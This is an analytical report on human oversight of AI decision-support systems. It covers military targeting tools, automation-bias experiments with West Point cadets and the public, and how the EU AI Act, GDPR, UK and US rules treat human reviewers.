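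A faster campaign could increase the total number of mistakes. A slower one gives staff a chance to learn from an early mistake and search the database for similar ones, which they can hardly do when the first 1,000 strikes take place in a day. Kochavi's figures also suggest that target lists grow when targets become easier to produce. If the list is fixed, a commander could fairly argue that a faster campaign strikes the same places sooner, so the total number of mistakes doesn't change. A short campaign might even spare civilians some of the other dangers of a long one.

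The evidence so far supports the critics' view of how commanders have used the time saved. In both Gaza and Iran, faster preparation reportedly produced many more targets, and nobody has described reviewers getting longer with each one. A commander could instead set a minimum review time for each target and let that limit the number of strikes. The benefit of longer reviews would also depend on how willing people are to reject a machine's advice, which researchers have tested in experiments with military cadets.

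### Why rules for autonomous weapons may miss systems that advise

Governments' discussions of military AI have focused mostly on autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) defines these as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Maven and Lavender fall outside this definition because a person has to act on their output. A treaty requiring human approval for every attack would therefore still allow an officer to approve targets in 20 seconds each.

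Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, developing targets, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate in the third phase, while decision support systems can shape several, including the second, when staff put a site on the target list. The risk from decision support systems is also less direct, because one that misidentifies a school does harm only if people act on the mistake, whereas an autonomous weapon can attack the school at once. In practice, the two kinds of system can be hard to tell apart when a person approves whatever the software recommends.

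Company contracts can have the same gap, because a limit on autonomous weapons does not by itself rule out advice to people who choose targets. Anthropic's terms restricted the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. When Anthropic refused to drop these limits in 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic is challenging the label in court. Meanwhile, according to press reports that CSIS cites, the military used Claude through Maven in the war against Iran.

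The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, including when they use advisory systems. The UN mission relied on that duty when it judged the strike on Minab, and didn't need to decide what Maven had done. But the duty applies to each attack, and it doesn't specify how accurate a briefing system must be or how long a person must spend reviewing its output. States that have joined the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review new weapons for legality, but they might not regard software that only advises as a weapon. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used solely for military purposes.

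Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways for governments to respond:

- They could add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons. This would make use of a forum that already exists, but those talks have focused on the moment of attack and might neglect how a target got on the list.
- They could start a separate process, which could deal with databases, staffing and review times but would have to begin from nothing.
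- They could take no specific approach and rely on the law as it stands.

According to the paper, any of these would be defensible, and the choice depends on political appetite. It recommends that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed, use what they have learned from the debate on autonomous weapons, and fund research on the gaps. These modest steps would not have changed anything at Centcom in February 2026, although governments might learn from the research what a useful rule would have to contain.

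Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for strict limits on the rest. Its demands are weaker for AI that informs decisions to use force. It wants armed forces to preserve human control and judgement, because the law of war places its duties on people. Few governments would publicly disagree. Cooper's statement about final decisions already sounds compliant, so the principle will have little effect unless someone can check how much time and information the decision-makers had.

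Campaigners want these systems suspended until rules exist. In *When algorithms go to war*, the Dutch peace organisation PAX, together with Privacy International, calls for a moratorium on AI in the use of force, explicitly including decision support. Küsters and Conradie want commitments that other countries can verify, but verification would be difficult because the relevant records are among an army's most closely guarded secrets.

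Diplomats have begun discussing the gap. According to SIPRI, reports of AI use in Gaza and Ukraine led policymakers to pay particular attention to decision support, and the UN General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) made recommendations to the states that met in Geneva that June. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding Maven. A March 2026 memo announced that it would become a permanent budget programme, and the request for the 2027 financial year includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system. A moratorium that includes the United States is therefore very unlikely in the near future.

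## How West Point cadets and the public respond to wrong advice

Nobody outside the US military knows how often staff reject a wrong suggestion from Maven. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in which people had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones with the help of an adviser that was often wrong. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that researchers from Georgetown University, the University of Pennsylvania and the US Military Academy at West Point compared 236 cadets with 702 young members of the public. The cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as the other participants did. The researchers suggest that military education made the difference, but the cadets were also far better at the task.

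### One round of the test

Participants first learn to recognise an enemy aircraft by the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. They practise on five clear pictures with no time limit, and find out after each one whether they were right. They then complete five easier rounds, followed by five harder ones.

In each round, a participant sees an aircraft with some features partly or fully hidden and has 10 or 7 seconds to call it friendly or enemy. A message then gives a team member's opinion, for example that a human analyst who is still in training has identified the aircraft as friendly. The screen also shows the participant's first answer, which they can keep or change.

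The message had nine versions. Eight of them varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the message described it as extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training, and whether its advice was right or wrong. In the ninth, the participant's team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the adviser described as tested was wrong as often as the one described as still being tested.

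The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory international relations course and took the test in May 2025. Of the 529 invited, 45% completed it, for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course marks. The researchers drew the public sample from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, selecting people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

### Counting the four outcomes

The researchers measured reliance using only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants in those rounds could check the advice against the picture. They sorted the results by whether the advice was right and whether the participant switched to it.

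| Outcome | Researchers' label | Public (1,592 rounds) | Cadets (516 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | Automation bias | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Correct advice rejected | Algorithm aversion | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Wrong advice rejected, or correct advice followed | Correct rejection, or correct use | 731 (45.9%) | 267 (51.7%) |

The percentages in the first row understate how often people followed wrong advice. The totals of 1,592 and 516 match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in about half of those. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%. The researchers' statistical model gives almost the same figures, with plausible ranges of 15% to 21% for the public and 4% to 12% for the cadets.

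The second row is harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that the cadets were just as reluctant as the public to accept correct advice, but the counts look too high to support that. The cadets received correct advice in roughly 260 rounds. They had been right 77% of the time in practice, and if they did as well here, the AI's advice simply matched their own answer in about 200 of those rounds. That leaves about 60 corrections they could have rejected, far fewer than the 229 counted. Most of the 229 therefore seem to be rounds in which a cadet was already right and kept her answer when the AI agreed. This way of counting may well hide a difference in algorithm aversion between the cadets and the public, in either direction.

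The same problem affects *c*, the share of wrong briefings that a person rejects in the worked example. A participant who misidentifies an aircraft and then gets wrong advice that agrees with her will usually keep her answer, and the coding seems to count this as a rejection. If so, the true *c* is lower than the 92% for cadets and 82% for the public that the figures above suggest.

### How cadets responded to the stated testing

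The cadets changed their answers more often when the message described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. However, the rates in the paper's text are inconsistent with the overall rates in its descriptive tables.

| Rounds in which participants changed their answer | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | 12.1% | 6.5% |
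| Human adviser | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Extensively tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| All advisers, from the descriptive tables | 23% | 14% |

The public's overall rate of 23% should fall between its rates for the two kinds of adviser, 12.1% and 11.1%, but it is close to their sum. This suggests that the researchers divided the changes under each kind of adviser by all the rounds with advice, instead of by the rounds with that kind. The explanation fits the public's figures very well but the cadets' only roughly, since their two rates add up to about 13%, so the discrepancy is not fully explained. If the explanation is right, the cadets changed their answers in about 17% of rounds with a tested adviser and 9% with an untested one, and the ratio between the two rates is unaffected.

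The researchers regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory it usually would be, because a tested system deserves more trust than an untested one. But the label was uninformative in this experiment, so cadets who relied on it were no better at telling good advice from bad. The result shows that cadets take assurances about a system into account, which helps only if the assurances are true.

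### Whether education explains the difference

During practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%. With only two possible answers, 52% is about what people would score by guessing. The spread of the public's scores was also close to what coin flips would produce, so many of these participants probably didn't understand the task or weren't trying hard. Someone who is guessing has no good reason to prefer her own answer to an AI's. If she switches to the AI's answer, she may be trusting the system too much, or she may have no better basis for choosing.

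The researchers adjusted for practice scores, and the gap between the groups remained. This is only weak evidence that something besides task skill contributes to the gap. A score from five rounds depends heavily on luck, especially among people who are mostly guessing, so adjusting for it removes only part of skill's effect.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the larger survey from which the public sample came, and its results give some support to the skill explanation. People who got every practice picture right later changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% of the time for people who got none right. At that rate, the cadets' better practice scores would explain only about 2 of the 9 percentage points between the cadets' and the public's overall switching rates. But luck in the practice scores makes the effect of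 skill look smaller than it is, so skill could explain several times as much.

The three years between the samples also matter, because OpenAI released ChatGPT after the public had taken the survey. The researchers reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is convincing about people's ability to identify aircraft, but their attitudes to AI advice may have changed. In the public sample, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. West Point's teaching or three years of seeing chatbots make mistakes could have made the cadets more sceptical.

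Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. The academy selects its students, and 59% of the cadets had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public sample. The cadets also all studied at one American institution, while the public came from nine countries. The cadets were answering a request from their course director and may just have tried harder.

In the researchers' model, a participant's background in AI made no detectable difference to how often they followed wrong advice. This counts somewhat against the idea that courses on AI protected the cadets, because people who knew more about AI would then be expected to follow wrong advice less often. But the measure of AI background was crude, and the result doesn't rule out an effect of military training in general, such as practice at deciding under time pressure.

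Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the study suggests training "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military today. The first claim is a reasonable hypothesis, which the researchers could test by teaching a random half of the next class about AI before the experiment and the other half afterwards. They could also coach members of the public until they identify 77% of the aircraft, then measure how much of the gap between them and the cadets remains.

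### People who know a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn designed the original survey to test a different hypothesis. They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to fall in between. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

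They scored each of the 9,000 adults on an index that combined a short quiz about AI, how much the person had heard about it, and experience with programming and AI applications. After advice from an AI, people at the bottom of the index changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate was 25% in the middle and 16% at the top.

The pattern fits the theory, but it only describes how readily people changed their answers. A switch from a wrong answer to a correct one counts the same as the reverse, so the pattern doesn't show how often people were misled. A separate analysis of people who had done badly in practice is more informative. Those with more background in AI made better use of its advice, with accuracy rising from around 50% to nearly 70%. There are also few people at the top of the index, since only 25 got both quiz questions fully right.

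The West Point researchers place the cadets further along this curve, past the point of greatest over-reliance, but that placement depends on which version of the curve is used. In the plain averages, switching peaks near an index of 0.2, well below the cadets' average of 0.41. In one of the fitted models, which adjusts for other characteristics, switching peaks at about 0.42, so the cadets should have been among the people most willing to switch. The researchers also weighted the cadets' index differently, so exact comparisons with the curve are unreliable.

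The curve may not describe people who use LLMs every day. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews research on these users and argues that the Dunning-Kruger comparison is too coarse. LLMs can improve the work of skilled and unskilled users alike while making them worse at judging their own performance.

### From aircraft pictures to command decisions

Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones is a real military task with a record of fatal mistakes. In 2003, American Patriot air defence missiles were involved in two accidents that killed three people, partly because the system misidentified friendly aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn note that the organisation had made a habit of leaving the system on its automated settings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use air defence incidents as one of their case studies in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), and so look to system design and organisational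 processes as well as training. An experiment on individuals who are free to reject the advice can't test how such habits, or orders from superiors, affect decisions.

The experiment is most relevant to junior staff who check a label against an image. Participants had a good chance of catching a mistake because they formed their own view first and could see the evidence. A commander may not be able to do either. War on the Rocks (2026) describes systems that filter out the alternatives and present a single best target for the commander to approve. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants never had to notice anything the adviser had failed to mention.

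Another experiment shows how much worse people can do when they cannot check the advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people a rapid series of images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to recall which mark it had. A humanoid robot gave a random opinion, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

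When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% of rounds to 54%. Their initial accuracy was close to the cadets' practice score, so being fairly good at a task does not protect people who cannot look again. Participants who reversed their answer had also been less confident in it than those who kept it. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real targeting procedures, and a talking robot may be more persuasive than a line of text. Still, a commander who reads a summary of intelligence she cannot inspect is in some ways closer to these participants than to the cadets with their aircraft pictures.

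Experience may protect officers from wrong advice less than one would hope. More experienced radiologists were harder to mislead, but Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. The cadets' results therefore can't simply be extended to the officers they will become.

Many command decisions also have no correct answer to check advice against. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months, on tasks that included validating targets. The cadets then had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war, answering on a five-step scale. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The share was about 48%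 with either kind of adviser. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

Some of these cadets might have changed their minds just because they were asked twice, since no group reconsidered the question without advice. They weren't necessarily wrong to change their minds, because a good argument is a reason to think again. But they did so much more readily than the cadets at West Point, on a question where neither they nor the researchers could check a picture to see who was right.

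## Laws that require a human to oversee or make the decision

Several laws now require a person to oversee a briefing system, or give people extra rights when no person has really made the decision. Lawmakers are relying on the overseer to reject wrong advice, which participants in many of the experiments failed to do. The laws differ on whether involving a person frees an organisation from its other duties. It mostly doesn't under the European Union's AI Act, but US federal agencies have cited human review to keep tools out of the strictest category.

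### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some and places the heaviest requirements on high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, public benefits, policing, asylum and the courts. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems and mainly binds providers, the companies that develop them.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

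- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The clause on automation bias applies especially to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which include briefings. But it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* describes this as a new kind of legal requirement that will be difficult to enforce. A provider could argue that an on-screen warning satisfies it, whether or not the warning helps anyone catch more mistakes. The physicians in Pakistan still missed errors after a course on using LLMs.

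Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This should catch more false matches, as long as the two don't tend to make the same mistakes. However, if the second check would be disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

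### What the organisation using the system must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

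Together, the two articles cover information, skill and authority, but not time, the fourth thing that effective control requires. A court might read time into "the necessary support", but Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, which include staffing. An office could train its staff well, let them override anything, give them only two minutes per case and still have a fair argument that it had complied.

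Article 26 also doesn't require deployers to measure how often overseers reject an output, or how often those rejections are correct. A deployer could therefore meet every duty on the list without learning anything about *c*, the share of wrong briefings that a person rejects.

Deployers must tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, even if it only assists with the decision, though separate rules apply to law enforcement. The British Home Office gives asylum applicants no such notice. According to the barristers' opinion, this omission is likely to be unlawful under British law.

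### Which briefings are high-risk

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act lists the uses that qualify, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how to read the list. According to the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the list. A provider can't avoid high-risk status by promising human oversight, because oversight is one of the duties that come with that status.

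Providers can exempt a listed system if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, although the Commission wants them to read the exemptions narrowly. A system that profiles people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their reliability or behaviour, can never be exempt. The loan officer's scoring system would therefore be high-risk however carefully she reviewed its labels.

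The exemption for preparatory tasks matters most for LLMs. According to the draft, software that gives an official the relevant legal provisions may qualify, but software that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case does not.

A summary of one person's file is harder to classify because it recommends nothing but determines which facts the reader sees first. In the draft's example of visa files, software may sort the documents into fixed folders without becoming high-risk, provided it doesn't hide any of them or label them as more or less useful. A summary leaves out most of the file, which is close to hiding it, so these general rules are probably best read as not exempting summaries. That would be sensible, given that Gemma's summaries of care records left out women's illnesses.

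The guidelines will not bind anyone even when they are final. Only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the EU delayed them by adopting an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and governments' slowness in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again.

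Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that introduces a scoring system in November 2027 and does not change its design might never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply even without such a change, but they have until 2 August 2030, according to the European Commission.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applies to all AI systems, high-risk or not. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that they now have to help their staff develop this knowledge, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

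There is still little official guidance on oversight. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the classification guidelines as a draft in mid-November 2026, and the Commission has until August 2027 to finish them. The Commission has also promised separate guidance on how to meet the requirements. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has produced its own guideline on Article 14.

A technical standard may eventually matter more than any of these laws. An engineer can test an override button by pressing it, but whether an overseer will press it at the right moment depends on the overseer, their workload and the case. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess a requirement that depends on such factors.

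The draft European standard on human oversight at least attempts it. The German standards institute, DIN, published the English version in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on reaction times, overload and testing for automation bias. If the Commission accepts the finished standard, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers, so a lot depends on what the test involves. Giving overseers outputs known to be wrong and counting how many they reject would measure *c* directly, while asking whether they have heard of automation bias would be nearly worthless.

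CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, introduced a temporary procedure for AI standards that lets them skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. If they skip the vote on this draft, they will address critics' comments only in the next version.

### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

European data protection law regulated automated decisions long before the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person must then have safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

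An obvious way to get around the word "solely" is to have an employee approve whatever the computer produces. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

In 2023 the Court of Justice decided a harder case, in which one company calculated the score and another company's employee made the decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the weights it gave to different facts as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the lender had refused the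 loan.

The Court ruled against SCHUFA on this point in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In a later case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data.

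The ruling is useful because a regulator can check reliance from records, without knowing what each employee was thinking. In the worked example, the person accepted 962 of 1,000 briefings, although only 900 were correct. An auditor who knew just those two totals could conclude that she had accepted at least 62 wrong ones. A perfect reviewer would have agreed with the system 900 times, so a high rate of agreement proves deference only if it is well above the system's accuracy.

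The Court didn't define "strongly". Banks that nearly always follow a low score clearly meet the test. The judge in Dane County, who often went against the formula, probably would not have met it even if EU law applied there. It is also uncertain how the Court's reasoning applies to an LLM's summary. A summary contains no probability, so lawyers would have to persuade a court that choosing which facts to include can amount to a decision.

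### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new version, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

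This wording makes explicit that a token signature doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, and the reference to profiling supports a similar approach to SCHUFA. But the British test depends on how the organisation took its decision, and it doesn't expressly make a credit agency responsible for a decision that a bank formally takes. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it, because it postdates Brexit. Ministers can also make regulations on whether particular kinds of human involvement are meaningful, which could clarify the test or weaken it.

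The bigger change is that organisations no longer need one of the three grounds in the EU's version to make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. They must inform the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Organisations are arguably less tempted to stage a human review as a result, because they can admit that a decision was automated without having broken the law.

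The stricter rules still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions. An asylum claim nearly always involves such data. If a caseworker only signed a decision that software had produced, the decision would be unlawful unless the applicant had explicitly consented or a specific legal exception applied. The case is harder if the caseworker weighs the claim herself but reads only an LLM's summary of it. She has clearly been involved, but the summary may have kept her from considering the facts that mattered.

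### The "principal basis" test in the United States

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued M-25-21, a memorandum that classifies a federal use of AI as high-impact if the output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test and monitor high-impact AI, train its operators, and give affected people a chance to appeal, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these safeguards.

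An output can be "a principal basis" for a decision without being the only one, so a tool doesn't automatically fall outside the category because a human reviewer also has other evidence. But the memorandum provides no simple way to tell how much weight an official gave to what she read, and the agency that wants to use the tool makes the first judgement.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs immigration enforcement, has relied heavily on this test. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) accuses it of exploiting a loophole. Emily Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that often challenges the Trump administration, though she writes in a personal capacity. In its inventory of AI uses, DHS acknowledged that several tools belonged to categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but concluded that they were not high-impact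 because, in Froude's paraphrase, it did not fully rely on their outputs to make decisions.

One of these tools is a surveillance tower made by the defence company Anduril. Its software scans camera images at the border, estimates whether an object is a person, and alerts agents. In its explanation, the department says the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go, and any encounter that follows can seriously affect a migrant's rights.

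The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. DHS can reasonably say that an agent who arrives at the scene sees for herself whether a person is there, and that she needs other grounds to arrest him. The alert is then a minor part of the basis for the arrest, but it is most of the basis for sending her. Since the memorandum covers actions as well as decisions, Froude's reading seems stronger for dispatch, if being approached by armed agents counts as a significant effect, as it surely does for many migrants.

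Her more general argument, that a person who has seen an AI's output can't review the matter without being influenced by it, is less convincing. The claim may be true, but an output can influence a decision without being its principal basis. Allegheny's screeners saw a score and still put considerable weight on the allegation and the family's records. If any influence were enough, almost every briefing that touches on rights would be high-impact, and agencies might spend their limited testing budgets on trivial tools.

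It would settle more cases to ask the narrower question of whether the official has a practical way to check the output against evidence that the system did not select. Froude also criticises how DHS classifies ELITE, an app that immigration agents use to map potential deportation targets in an area. An agent could look up each person on the map in official records before acting. If she acts on the map without checking, the app's selection is plainly a principal basis for her action. DHS could publish its checking procedure without revealing any targets.

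The EU would probably apply a different test to the tower. The AI Act's list includes systems for detecting people in border control, whether or not an agent reviews their output. The four sets of rules treat the reviewer as follows.

| Rules | What brings a system or decision under them | What a human reviewer changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The system's intended use is on a list | Nothing, unless the system's task fits a narrow exemption |
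| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision is based solely on automated processing | Real review takes the decision outside the rule, but a score can be the decision |
| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision lacks meaningful human involvement | Meaningful review takes the decision outside the rule |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The output is a principal basis for a significant decision or action | Agencies may conclude that the output was not a principal basis |

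### Assumptions that the EU's data protection supervisor rejects

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has expressed more doubt about human reviewers than any of these laws reflects. Its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that the Supervisor considers wrong or too optimistic. The paper offers no legal interpretation, so agencies and companies don't have to follow it.

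The Supervisor argues that a decision can be automated even if a person supervises the system. By the time a recommendation appears, the software has chosen which data matter and drawn inferences from them. If the person accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it, the process is equivalent to an automated one. The Supervisor therefore recommends a "presumption of automation by default". Where staff rely heavily on a system's advice, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and design the oversight to match. This is nearly the reverse of American practice, where having a reviewer counts as a reason for lighter rules.

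Another requirement is that reviewers have the authority to disagree. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Formal authority to override software may not help much either. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do it. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Under Article 26, these advisers would have had a good complaint about training and authority, and a weaker one about workload.

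The Supervisor also warns against expecting a system to hand over the cases it can't deal with, since it may fail to recognise them. The Supervisor rejects the idea that combining a person and a machine automatically improves decisions, which is consistent with the worked example. It also doubts that explanations necessarily improve oversight. Article 14 depends on several of these assumptions to some degree, since the abilities it lists help only if the overseer has the time and incentive to use them.

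*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) identifies the Act's focus on one overseer and one system as another weakness. Banks argues that professional judgement depends on relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected. A caseworker who gets a fluent answer from an LLM may stop asking the colleague at the next desk, and may lose her best chance of hearing that the answer is wrong. This is plausible, but Banks presents it as a theory and doesn't measure whether such conversations become rarer.

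### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

The most influential critic of these laws is Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world and made two objections. First, the evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, because everyone assumes they can, the policies legitimise systems that governments should not be using.

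The second objection is more serious. Suppose a benefits office wants to buy a score that is often wrong. An oversight rule lets the office concede that the score is imperfect and answer that a caseworker makes the final decision, when it would otherwise have to defend the score's accuracy. The vendor can say the same. If the caseworker follows a wrong score, she is the obvious person to blame, although she had no say in buying it. Admiral Cooper's statement about Maven offered much the same reassurance, although most of these laws do not cover military uses.

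Green would move the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US agencies, similarly argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system, and that having a reviewer present does not give anyone that power.

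The best reply to Green is that the AI Act also sets requirements on data, accuracy and risk management. Article 14 presents oversight as a way to deal particularly with risks that remain after a provider has met those requirements. Once the rules apply, a company can't lawfully sell a badly inaccurate high-risk system on the grounds that a person will check it.

People in the loop also have roles other than catching errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be there to justify a decision, to take responsibility for it or to protect the dignity of the person it affects. They want lawmakers to specify the person's role and to regulate the person and the machine as one system. An asylum applicant might reasonably want a human to hear her claim even if that person were no more accurate than software. This is a good reason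 to keep a human involved, but it doesn't support the officials Green criticizes, who claim that human oversight makes a faulty system safe.

Another objection to requiring proof in advance is that a slow approval process would delay useful systems along with harmful ones. Unaided officials make mistakes too, and usually no one has tested their accuracy. A strict rule might have stopped Penda's tool after its disappointing first month. Green's proposal could address this by allowing limited trials, which would produce the evidence an agency needs for wider use.

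With that change, Green's alternative looks better than current law for decisions as serious as asylum or benefits. The evidence he wants is often cheap to collect. Under his rule, the Home Office would have had to test its caseworkers on the withdrawn summaries, or run a similar test, before giving them all the tool.

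## Design safeguards and how well they have worked in tests

Green proposes requiring agencies to prove that their oversight works. They could draw on hundreds of experiments, but would find few safeguards with consistent results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

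Vaccaro and colleagues express differences in standard deviations so that they can compare experiments with different scoring. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a fairly large improvement, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, a small loss. The second result depended heavily on which of them was better at the task. The pair did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, but 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was better.

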